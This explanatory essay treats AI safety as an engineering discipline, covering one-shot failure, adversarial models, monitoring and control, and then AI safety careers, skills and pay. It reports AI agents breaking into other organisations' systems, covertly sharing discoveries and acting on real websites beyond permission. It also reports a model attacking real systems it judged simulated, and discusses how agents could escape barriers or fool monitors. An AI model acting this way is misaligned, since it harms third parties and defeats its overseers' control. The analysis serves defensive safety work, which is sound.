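*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) begins with NASA's Viking 1 lander, which had worked on Mars for six years when its battery began to fade. Its designers had expected that it would need fixes, so they had made it possible to update its software by radio. In November 1982, engineers sent an update to protect the battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so NASA could not send a correction and never regained contact. AI developers similarly expect to retrain or shut down a model that misbehaves, but a fault in a sufficiently capable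 model could prevent them from doing either.

Yudkowsky's next example is the Mars Observer, which NASA lost in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel vapours leaked past a valve, built up over 11 months of weightlessness and exploded. NASA understood the physics and could test parts in a vacuum chamber, but not in the exact conditions of the flight. AI developers understand their models much less well, and they can safely experiment only on models too weak to defeat humanity. The change from such a model to a superintelligence would be far greater than the change from a vacuum chamber to space. A capable system can also work out what it could get away with, so its good behaviour when it has little power doesn't show how it would behave with much more.

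Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, drew a scale of how hard it might be to align superintelligent AI, with "trivial" and "steam engine" at the easy end. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, thinks the problem belongs at that end if developers only have to train away faults they can easily detect, and that they will probably succeed in that case.

Dickens (2026) argues in *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* that even a fairly easy problem is extremely dangerous if one oversight would kill everyone. The inventors of the steam engine had many tries. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, but Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot did not produce a steam-powered vehicle until 1769. Cugnot's vehicle had no brakes, which no earlier steam machine had needed, and it allegedly hit a wall.

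Some readers objected that Olah's scale may measure the total effort needed, and that at the easy end current methods might keep working as models improve. Another objected that the possibility of a new fault at any step does not make one likely at the next. Byrnes argues that gradual progress offers little protection. If people feared that a large nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere, they could not rule this out by testing a bomb a tenth of the size, then two tenths, and so on. This is a good reply if the danger begins at a threshold, but not if smaller versions of the problem appear first.

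Carlsmith (2024) points out in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* that developers can still learn from failures that do not end in catastrophe, such as by catching a model trying to take over. People also sometimes get complicated things right the first time, usually by practising in similar but safer conditions. Two months before the first Moon landing, for example, the crew of Apollo 10 flew a lander to within about 15 kilometres of the surface.

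Yudkowsky agrees that developers can learn something from earlier systems, so the dispute is about whether they can learn enough. Suppose that, without any preparation, the first superintelligent system would have ten fatal faults. Each has a 90 per cent chance of appearing in a weaker model, where developers can fix it. If the faults are independent, the chance that all ten appear is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. If each has a 99 per cent chance of appearing, the chance that all ten do is about 90 per cent. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Yudkowsky's examples show that faults can escape careful tests, but not how many would escape in this case. They are good reason to treat the first superintelligent system as exceptionally dangerous, but they cannot establish that it will fail.

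Another reply is that somebody already knew about the causes of most disasters. Engineers warned against launching *Challenger*, and the Nimrod's hot duct had been too close to its fuel system for decades. Even France in 1940, Yudkowsky's example of a country that had only one chance, fits this pattern, because French war games had suggested that German troops might get through the Ardennes. Better use of existing knowledge might have prevented all three disasters.

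This reply works better for old technologies than for new ones. Nobody seems to have foreseen the Mars Observer's leak. Investigators who search the records after an accident also usually find some warning, and they can easily forget how many similar warnings were not followed by an accident.

Smaller failures have already given some warning about AI. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded urgent action after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. Companies have also responded to less serious incidents. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had submitted a form on a real website when it should not have. *Governance earns its keep when it stops a successful-looking task* (Neely, 2026) reports that, although the incident did little harm, the company switched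 off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it had proven that its monitoring worked.

Dangerous behaviour can therefore appear long before models can do irreparable damage. But an agent that waits for a real opportunity, like the one in the theorist's model, would give no warning.

### Theory that nobody can test

Theorists face the same problem of having only one try. Soares (2023) argues in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* that developers will eventually have to trust a new theory of how AI systems think in conditions where nobody has tested it. Newton's mechanics, for example, made very accurate predictions for centuries but fails at speeds near that of light. The only warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight error in the predicted orbit of Mercury.

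Engineers would add that people rarely develop a theory as good as Newton's until they have something to test it on. A reader of Soares's essay gives the example of the Wright brothers, who started from published data on wings. When their gliders performed badly, they found that much of the data was wrong, made their own measurements and designed better wings. They learned to control an aircraft because they had a glider good enough to practise on.

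This criticism seems right for theory developed with no systems to study, which was largely MIRI's situation in 2015. It applies less to theory today, because researchers can test many ideas about deception or hidden aims on existing models. They still cannot test how a superintelligent system would behave.

### When the machine may be an opponent

Aircraft are hard to make safe mainly because they have so many parts. Engineers understand the parts and can test them, so they concentrate on keeping failure rates low and managing how the parts interact. A system built around a frontier model may have only a few parts: the model, some tools and the software that connects them. Most of the danger is in the model, which nobody understands well. The model may also work against its operators, or help someone who wants to do harm. Making it safe may therefore have more in common with protecting a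 bank from a dishonest employee than with certifying an aircraft.

If a barrier blocks all but one in 1,000 of the ways out of a test environment, a random fault would get through 0.1 per cent of the time. An agent that tries 1,000 randomly chosen ways has a 63 per cent chance of getting out, so the failure rate for random faults greatly understates the risk from such an agent.

The same concern affects methods for analysing organisations. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* describes a study that applied FRAM, a method for tracing how small everyday variations combine to cause trouble, to AI companies. FRAM assumes the variations come from people doing their best under pressure. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption fails if an agent is gaming its controls.

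Engineers can adapt to an opponent. Barak argues that detection matters more than prevention for the most dangerous uses, because an attacker has to defeat a barrier only once but must avoid detection every time. If a monitor detects just 1 per cent of the agent's failed attempts, and staff stop the agent at the first alert, the agent's chance of getting out falls from 63 to about 9 per cent. This requires a monitor that the agent cannot disable or fool, and staff who act on the alert, which OpenAI's staff did not do in June.

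Engineers can also assume that the model is untrustworthy and aim to design a system that is safe anyway, as STPA already allows. *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) discusses STPA for agents built on language models.

The adversarial objection is therefore a strong argument against borrowing failure rates from aviation, but a weaker one against safety engineering as a whole. It also rests on a gap in current knowledge rather than a permanent limit. Developers do not yet know how to ensure that a capable model will not turn against them, and alignment research has traditionally aimed to find out how.

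### Where the system ends

Long sees unsolved scientific problems in applying safety methods to advanced AI, starting with where to draw the system's boundary. Engineers overlook risks they are responsible for if they draw it too tightly, and have to answer for things they cannot control if they draw it too widely.

The attack on Hugging Face shows how hard this can be. OpenAI ran its agents separately, but they shared discoveries through a software service. In *Agent-Boundary Uncertainty*, Autio (2026) asks whether "the agent" in this case was the model's learned values, a single run, a run with its tools and memory, or the whole group. The answer affects the remedy, because an engineer who looks at a single run may try to retrain the model, whereas one who looks at the group will also cut the channel between runs.

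A similar difficulty arises if the hazard is that a model pursues a goal its developers did not intend. To analyse this hazard, engineers need to know what it means for a trained network to have a goal, how to detect one and whether it will last. Long points out that these are the scientific problems researchers study in *agent foundations*, a branch of theory about what agents are and how they reason.

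But engineers do not always need the answers. They have always drawn boundaries to suit the task, and OpenAI could add a second layer of network isolation without deciding what an agent is. Long's argument has much more force against a company's claim that a model can be trusted because of its aims than against barriers that would hold whatever those aims are.

### The Moonrise Problem

On 5 October 1960 an American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. The officers who assessed the report doubted it because the system was new, international tension was fairly low and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. They did not launch a counter-attack. The radar had picked up its own signals reflected from the rising Moon, a possibility its designers had not foreseen.

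Wentworth's *The Moonrise Problem* takes this story from the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, who used it to show the limits of proving programs correct. Engineers who forget the Moon when they write the program will probably forget it when they write the specification too, so a proof that the two match would not reveal the mistake. Training a system on invented examples of nuclear war does not help either, because the people who invent them will leave out the same things.

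Wentworth suggests a way round this for a future AI system that predicts real-world data well, even in new situations. To make good predictions about wars, the system would probably need some internal representation of whether a nuclear exchange has begun. Researchers would find this representation and use it as the alarm, so they would not have to list every possible cause of a false one. They would then try to prove two things:

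- The pattern behind the representation is real, so any better model must agree with it wherever it has already predicted correctly.
- Many different systems, including the human brain, would represent the same thing separately from everything else, so the alarm means what people think it means.

The concept might still stop making sense. For example, if manufacturers built a range of vehicles between cars and trucks, nobody could sort the new ones into "cars" and "trucks". Wentworth thinks the system could in principle detect such a change and call in a person.

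This is a proposal for research, not a method that engineers can use. Nobody has proved either property for a large model, and Wentworth assumes that the system predicts well in new conditions. The proposal is still a valuable example of what theory could contribute, because it states fairly precisely what would have to be true.

Engineers can also partly protect against dangers they did not imagine. The officers at Thule avoided disaster because they had information that did not come from the radar. The circuit added to the Therac-25 stops the beam whenever it measures too much radiation, whatever the cause. Designing such safeguards requires imagining the harm, but not every way it could happen. The safeguards also need time to work, and Smith worried about proposed systems that would decide on a launch within seconds.

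### What each kind of work gives the other

Theorists give engineers hazards to analyse. Researchers discussed scheming long before any model could do it, and it is now a factor in estimates about real companies, such as Greenblatt's in *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*. Greenblatt estimated only about a 15 per cent chance that the evidence would be good enough to bring the chance of scheming down to 3 per cent. Both figures are personal judgements, not measured rates.

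Engineering ideas also improve theory. Dung and Mai, for example, borrowed the idea of common-cause failure for their comparison of alignment techniques.

Incidents also show theorists which of their assumptions are wrong. In a simple model, an agent that is waiting for a chance to misbehave will behave well when it suspects a test. Mythos 5 did the opposite in July 2026, when it attacked real systems after persuading itself that they were simulated. It was trying to finish its task, and believing the systems weren't real removed a reason to stop.

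A theorist could revise the model so that *p*, the agent's estimate that the situation is real, depends partly on what the agent wants to do. This version would predict that weak evidence of real harm has little effect, while unmistakable evidence has a large one. Anthropic's replays of the Mythos 5 run fit this prediction, since Mythos 5 stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. Engineers could then test other AI models the same way and put clear warnings on real systems that an agent might otherwise mistake for part of an exercise.

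## The skills the work needs and how people acquire them

Safety engineering draws on several professions, and few people are good at all of them. The table lists each task and the skill it needs.

| Task | Skill | How people learn it | How they show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find out how working parts can cause harm together | Systems thinking | Analysing real systems alongside an experienced facilitator | An analysis that led designers to change something |
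| Estimate failure rates and interpret test results | Probability and statistics | University courses, reworking published calculations | Estimates with stated assumptions that hold up against later records |
| Build monitors, safeguards and test environments | Software and machine-learning engineering | Engineering jobs, reproducing published experiments | Working code that other people use |
| Anticipate deliberate attacks | Security | Hacking contests, supervised attacks on test systems | Weaknesses found and fixed |
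| Design work that a human supervisor can do | Human factors | Psychology or ergonomics, watching operators at work | Trials in which ordinary operators notice planted faults |
| Work out why something went wrong | Incident investigation | Studying accident reports, helping to investigate near misses | Recommendations that stop the problem from recurring |
| Justify a decision to run the system | Writing arguments that others can attack | Drafting safety cases and reviewing other people's | A case that improved under hostile review |

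Some of these skills are careers in themselves. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation offered up to £100,032 for a human factors specialist in *Band 3 Human Factors Nuclear Safety Inspector*, a job advertisement that closed in July 2026.

Engineers who want others to be able to attack their arguments need to make claims specific enough to check. "The limiter is highly reliable" gives a reviewer little to check. If the engineer writes "The limiter stopped the pump in all 3,000 trials, but we never tried a frozen sensor", the reviewer can work out that the failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000 and can see which test is missing.

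### The standing to stop a launch

Skill is of little use if managers can ignore the engineer's advice, as they did when they overruled the engineers who opposed launching *Challenger*. Safety engineers therefore also need the authority to delay a launch, or direct access to someone who has it, and they must be able to use either without losing their jobs.

One way to protect this standing is to keep safety staff out of the project's chain of command. *Safety Case Engineer*, a 2026 job advertisement from the UK Atomic Energy Authority, which researches nuclear fusion, places the job in the Office of the Chief Engineer. The engineer presents each safety case to senior safety boards, so the argument reaches people other than a project manager who wants to start on time.

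An outside regulator gives stronger protection because the company cannot fire the regulator's inspectors. Laws can also protect employees. California's SB 53 bars AI developers from retaliating against staff who assess catastrophic risks and report a serious danger.

It also helps to have a rule that work stops unless somebody shows it is safe. All these arrangements work better if people use them for small problems. An engineer whose company has never delayed anything has little reason to believe it will delay its most important launch.

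### What employers were looking for in 2026

Much of the engineering at AI companies consists of building detectors and tools. Anthropic's *ML/Research Engineer, Safeguards* (2025, updated August 2026) describes an engineer who trains programs to recognise misuse, including attacks spread over many conversations. The engineer also defends AI agents against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. OpenAI's *Software Engineer, Safety Engineering* describes a job building the internal tools that other staff use to label data and examine failures, including in conversations about mental health.

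These companies also hire people for knowledge unrelated to programming. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) counted 32 openings at Anthropic in July for people to prevent misuse, including specialists in explosives, nuclear weapons and financial scams. Pay was in the mid to upper $200,000s.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) does research and checks companies' work. One possible duty in its *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* role is to review developers' safety cases before a model's release. Its *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations* is closer to traditional hazard analysis. Staff work out in detail how people might lose control of an AI agent, then tell AISI's testers which experiments would show whether that could happen.

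Driverless-car companies want people who can apply older methods to new software. Waymo's *System Safety Engineer* leads hazard analyses, helps review whether software is ready, and checks that safeguards work on the road. Woven by Toyota's *System Safety Engineer* turns safety goals into a design that others can verify. For its *Systems Engineer* role, the Canadian company Waabi asked for three years' experience, Python and knowledge of methods such as STPA.

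In the nuclear industry, one engineer writes the safety case and another, at the regulator, looks for its weaknesses. The main work in ONR's *Band 3 Nuclear Safety Inspector Fault Analysis* job is assessing operators' probabilistic models and pressing for improvements. Space companies need similar skills. Virgin Galactic (2026) sought an engineer to build fault trees and mentor junior staff, and a job board listed Blue Origin's *Senior System Safety Engineer* (2026) with pay of about $174,000.

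OpenAI also advertised a research job, OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations*. The table compares it with six of the others.

| Job | Background wanted | Pay per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, safeguards engineer | 4 years in machine learning or research engineering | $350,000–$500,000 |
| OpenAI, safety researcher | Doctorate or other relevant degree, 2 years in AI safety, 4 in research engineering | $295,000–$445,000 plus shares |
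| OpenAI, safety software engineer | 5 years in software; no direct AI experience needed | $185,000–$385,000 plus shares |
| Waymo, system safety engineer | Degree, 7 years in safety engineering, programming | $196,000–$248,000 plus bonus and shares |
| AI Security Institute, researcher or engineer | Research on language models, or strong software engineering | Usually £85,000–£95,000 |
| ONR, fault analysis inspector | Degree, chartered status or equivalent, probabilistic safety analysis | £83,292–£100,032 |
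| UKAEA, safety case engineer | Degree, significant experience of safety cases | £57,117 |

At $1.30 to the pound, Anthropic's lowest salary for its engineer is about three times what AISI expects to pay people who may review such companies' safety cases. AISI's pension contribution of about £12,800 a year hardly narrows the gap. Governments will find it hard to keep good reviewers while the companies under review pay so much more.

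Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic asked for experience with fault trees, HAZOP or STPA in these three advertisements, while Waymo asked for years of experience in hazard analysis. A few advertisements cannot show the expertise of a whole company's staff, but they fit the criticism that AI developers make little use of older safety methods. An engineer from aviation or nuclear power might therefore bring useful skills to an AI company, but would probably have to learn machine learning to get hired.

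### Research and engineering in AI safety

At the AI Security Institute, research scientists propose experiments, analyse the results and write the reports, while research engineers build the systems that make those experiments possible and fast. The institute hires people who fall anywhere between the two roles.

In late 2025, MATS Research, which trains people for AI safety research, interviewed 23 managers, research leads and funders. They said AI companies divide the work between researchers, who test new safety ideas, and "implementation" engineers, who put those ideas into products. An implementation engineer might have to make a model give fewer harmful answers without making it worse at programming or following instructions. Companies usually fill these jobs with engineers they already employ, because the work requires years of experience and familiarity with the company's own systems.

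The careers organisation 80,000 Hours distinguishes leads, who choose the research, from contributors, who carry it out. In *AI safety technical research*, as it stood in August 2026, it says that most leads have a doctorate but many contributors don't need one. It adds that theoretical research relies more on proofs than on programming and offers far fewer jobs.

### Which jobs are hardest to fill

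The survey evidence is thin. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) drew on answers from 38 people running organisations that work on advanced AI. They had trouble finding chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who understood AI. 80,000 Hours did not report how many people gave each answer, so it is unclear how common each problem was.

MATS Research's interviewees most needed senior researchers who could supervise others. An organisation with money for ten junior researchers may hire only two because nobody has time to guide the rest. It then prefers people who need little guidance, which makes it harder for beginners to gain the experience needed to supervise others.

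Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), which reviews the published evidence, finds that research managers are especially scarce and that a good one need not be a great researcher. Senior operations staff are also hard to find. Security is another gap, since nearly half of the AI company jobs in one analysis of 80,000 Hours' job board required security skills. Zurek warns that much of the evidence comes from a few organisations. One of them, MATS Research, trains people to fill these jobs, so it has some interest in reporting a shortage.

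Beginners face strong competition. Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) found 69 open jobs at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June, of which about four (6 per cent) were open to people early in their careers. The count excludes the largest AI companies and unadvertised jobs, but many unadvertised jobs are senior, so beginners' odds may be even worse. 80,000 Hours concludes that people often just need initiative and a willingness to learn, which seems too optimistic for someone with no work experience.

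Employers outside AI safety compete for some of the same people. *Hardest IT roles to fill in 2026 and what's changed*, an article from the trade publication CIO.com, reports that AI and cybersecurity tied as the hardest skills to hire for in its survey of technology executives.

### When AI writes the code

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. This leaves people to decide what the code should do and to check whether it does.

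Suppose a team spends 60 per cent of its time writing code and the rest specifying, reviewing and testing it. If AI makes the writing ten times as fast and nothing else changes, the team produces only about 2.2 times as much, and specification, review and testing take up 87 per cent of its time. To go any faster, the team has to improve its reviewing or do less of it, and doing less is much easier.

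MATS Research's interviews give some evidence that good review is scarce. Managers said that experienced engineers noticed when AI-written code was poorly designed and told the AI how to correct it, but that junior engineers often accepted the code uncritically and someone later had to rewrite it. These are impressions, not measurements, but they fit Anthropic's experience in spring 2026, when it was producing practice tasks for its models faster than it could check them. AISI already expects applicants to be able to supervise AI agents and verify their work.

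An AI agent could write the water plant's limiter program in seconds, but a person still has to decide what it should do if the sensor repeats exactly the same number for an hour or sends nothing at all. If the agent writes both the program and the tests, it may make the same wrong assumption in both, and every test will pass. Someone should therefore write the important tests from the hazard analysis before looking at the code. A second AI model can help with the review, but models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

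Organisations that MATS Research interviewed expected to need fewer junior people for routine technical work within two to five years. That creates a problem for later, because today's experienced reviewers developed their judgement partly by writing routine code and seeing it fail. Companies that want good reviewers in ten years will have to let beginners do some work that AI could do faster. The interviewees suggested giving trainees access to large shared codebases so they learn to find their way around them.

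### What physical engineers can do

Much of the work of preventing catastrophes involves physical equipment such as pipes, fans and locks. As of November 2024, 80,000 Hours' *Engineering skills* recommends biomedical, chemical and electrical engineering as the most useful branches. It suggests that engineers could improve laboratory containment, ventilation, protective equipment and systems that detect dangerous microbes.

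Laboratories that handle dangerous microbes keep the air pressure inside lower than in the corridor, so that air leaks inwards, and filter the air before releasing it. If the fan that removes air fails while the fan that supplies it keeps running, the pressure rises and contaminated air flows out. Engineers therefore add an interlock that stops the supply fan. They also have to calculate how long to keep people out after a spill. If fresh air mixes evenly and replaces the room's volume *n* times an hour, the fraction of airborne particles left after *t* hours is:

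e^(−*nt*)

At six air changes an hour, 99 per cent of the particles are gone after about 46 minutes. Twelve changes an hour would halve the wait, but the fans would use more energy.

Engineers should look for the weakest part of a design. For example, if a protective mask's filter lets through 0.03 per cent of particles but 2 per cent leak in around the edge, the wearer breathes in about 2 per cent. A filter ten times as good would make almost no difference. A better seal, or a design that fits more face shapes, would help much more.

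Engineers can also protect the computers that run AI models by building casings that reveal tampering, chips that run only approved software, and power switches that no program can override. Fellows writes in *AI Safety and Governance*, a page for physical engineers, that people who understand AI chips and their supply chains can help governments plan. But 80,000 Hours warns that engineers can cause harm by accident, since many technologies have dangerous uses as well as good ones. For instance, making AI chips more efficient also makes it cheaper to build dangerous models.

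### Degrees, certificates and courses

Most physical safety engineers start with an engineering degree. Large employers often move graduates between departments, which is good training for later working out how those departments' products interact. In Britain, engineers can then apply for chartered status, which requires other engineers to judge their experience. Safety case engineers at the UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA) also need a strong knowledge of hazard and operability studies (HAZOP), according to a UKAEA list of qualifications.

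Functional-safety certificates cover the standards for electronic safeguards. The German testing company TÜV Rheinland offers short courses on IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 that end in an exam, and it requires several years' experience for its engineer certificate. Such a certificate is good evidence that someone knows the standard but weaker evidence of judgement, which no short exam can test well. Carmakers usually want both knowledge of the standard and judgement. Waymo required its *Functional Safety Engineer* to have at least ten years' experience and to have seen a complete safety case through from concept to production.

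People can learn assurance from the University of York's courses on safety-critical systems and from AMLAS, its free guide to making a safety case for a machine-learning component. The STPA handbook is also free.

People moving into AI safety usually take a different route. The leaders in 80,000 Hours' survey most often recommended courses from BlueDot, a training organisation, followed by fellowships such as MATS. Several thought that a BlueDot course or a fellowship could give someone with one to three years of relevant experience enough background in AI for jobs other than technical research. As a rough test for engineering jobs on research teams, Google DeepMind has suggested asking whether the applicant can reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours.

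### A first project

A beginner who can program a little could build a small version of the water plant in a few weekends:

1. Write a simulation of a tank, a dosing pump and a sensor whose reading is ten minutes old. Use a simple rule or a small language model as the agent that sets the dose.
2. List the agent's unsafe commands using STPA's four questions, and choose three to investigate.
3. Add a limiter that reads the same sensor, then make the sensor read too low and count the overdoses. Give the limiter its own sensor and count again.
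4. Run at least 300 varied simulations of the final design. If none ends in an overdose, use the rule of three to put an upper limit on the failure rate.
5. Write a one-page safety case and ask someone to find what is wrong with it.

The beginner should then publish the code, the safety case, the critic's objections and the changes they led to. The leaders in 80,000 Hours' survey strongly advised applicants to make their work public. Most applicants can show that they have built something, but evidence that they changed a design because someone proved them wrong is less common.

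### Whether to work inside an AI company

Some people doubt that safety staff should work at AI companies. A respected safety team helps a company win the trust of customers, regulators and new recruits, even if the team never changes a decision. Some safety work also makes the product easier to sell, such as work that makes a model follow instructions reliably. 80,000 Hours recommends the career overall, but it warns that working at a leading AI company could do harm and that experts disagree about which work is beneficial.

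Defenders of these jobs reply that outsiders cannot do much of the work. Only someone with access to a company's systems can build its monitors or fix its training, and according to MATS Research, nobody outside the leading companies can properly study implementation work. Outside investigators also rely on employees to tell them where to look. Defenders also argue that if everyone who worries about catastrophe stayed away, less worried people would make those decisions instead.

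Recent events support both sides. In 2026 OpenAI held back its largest planned training run, but it later dismissed a researcher who had co-led its safety case programme. The reply is convincing for jobs in which a person can change what the company builds, but much weaker for jobs that mainly involve describing the company's good intentions.

An applicant can find out which kind of job is on offer by asking when the safety team last delayed a release, who can overrule it, and what its former members may say in public. Applicants would also be wise to write down in advance what would justify resigning, because people get used to small compromises and leaving gets harder after a few years on $350,000 or more.
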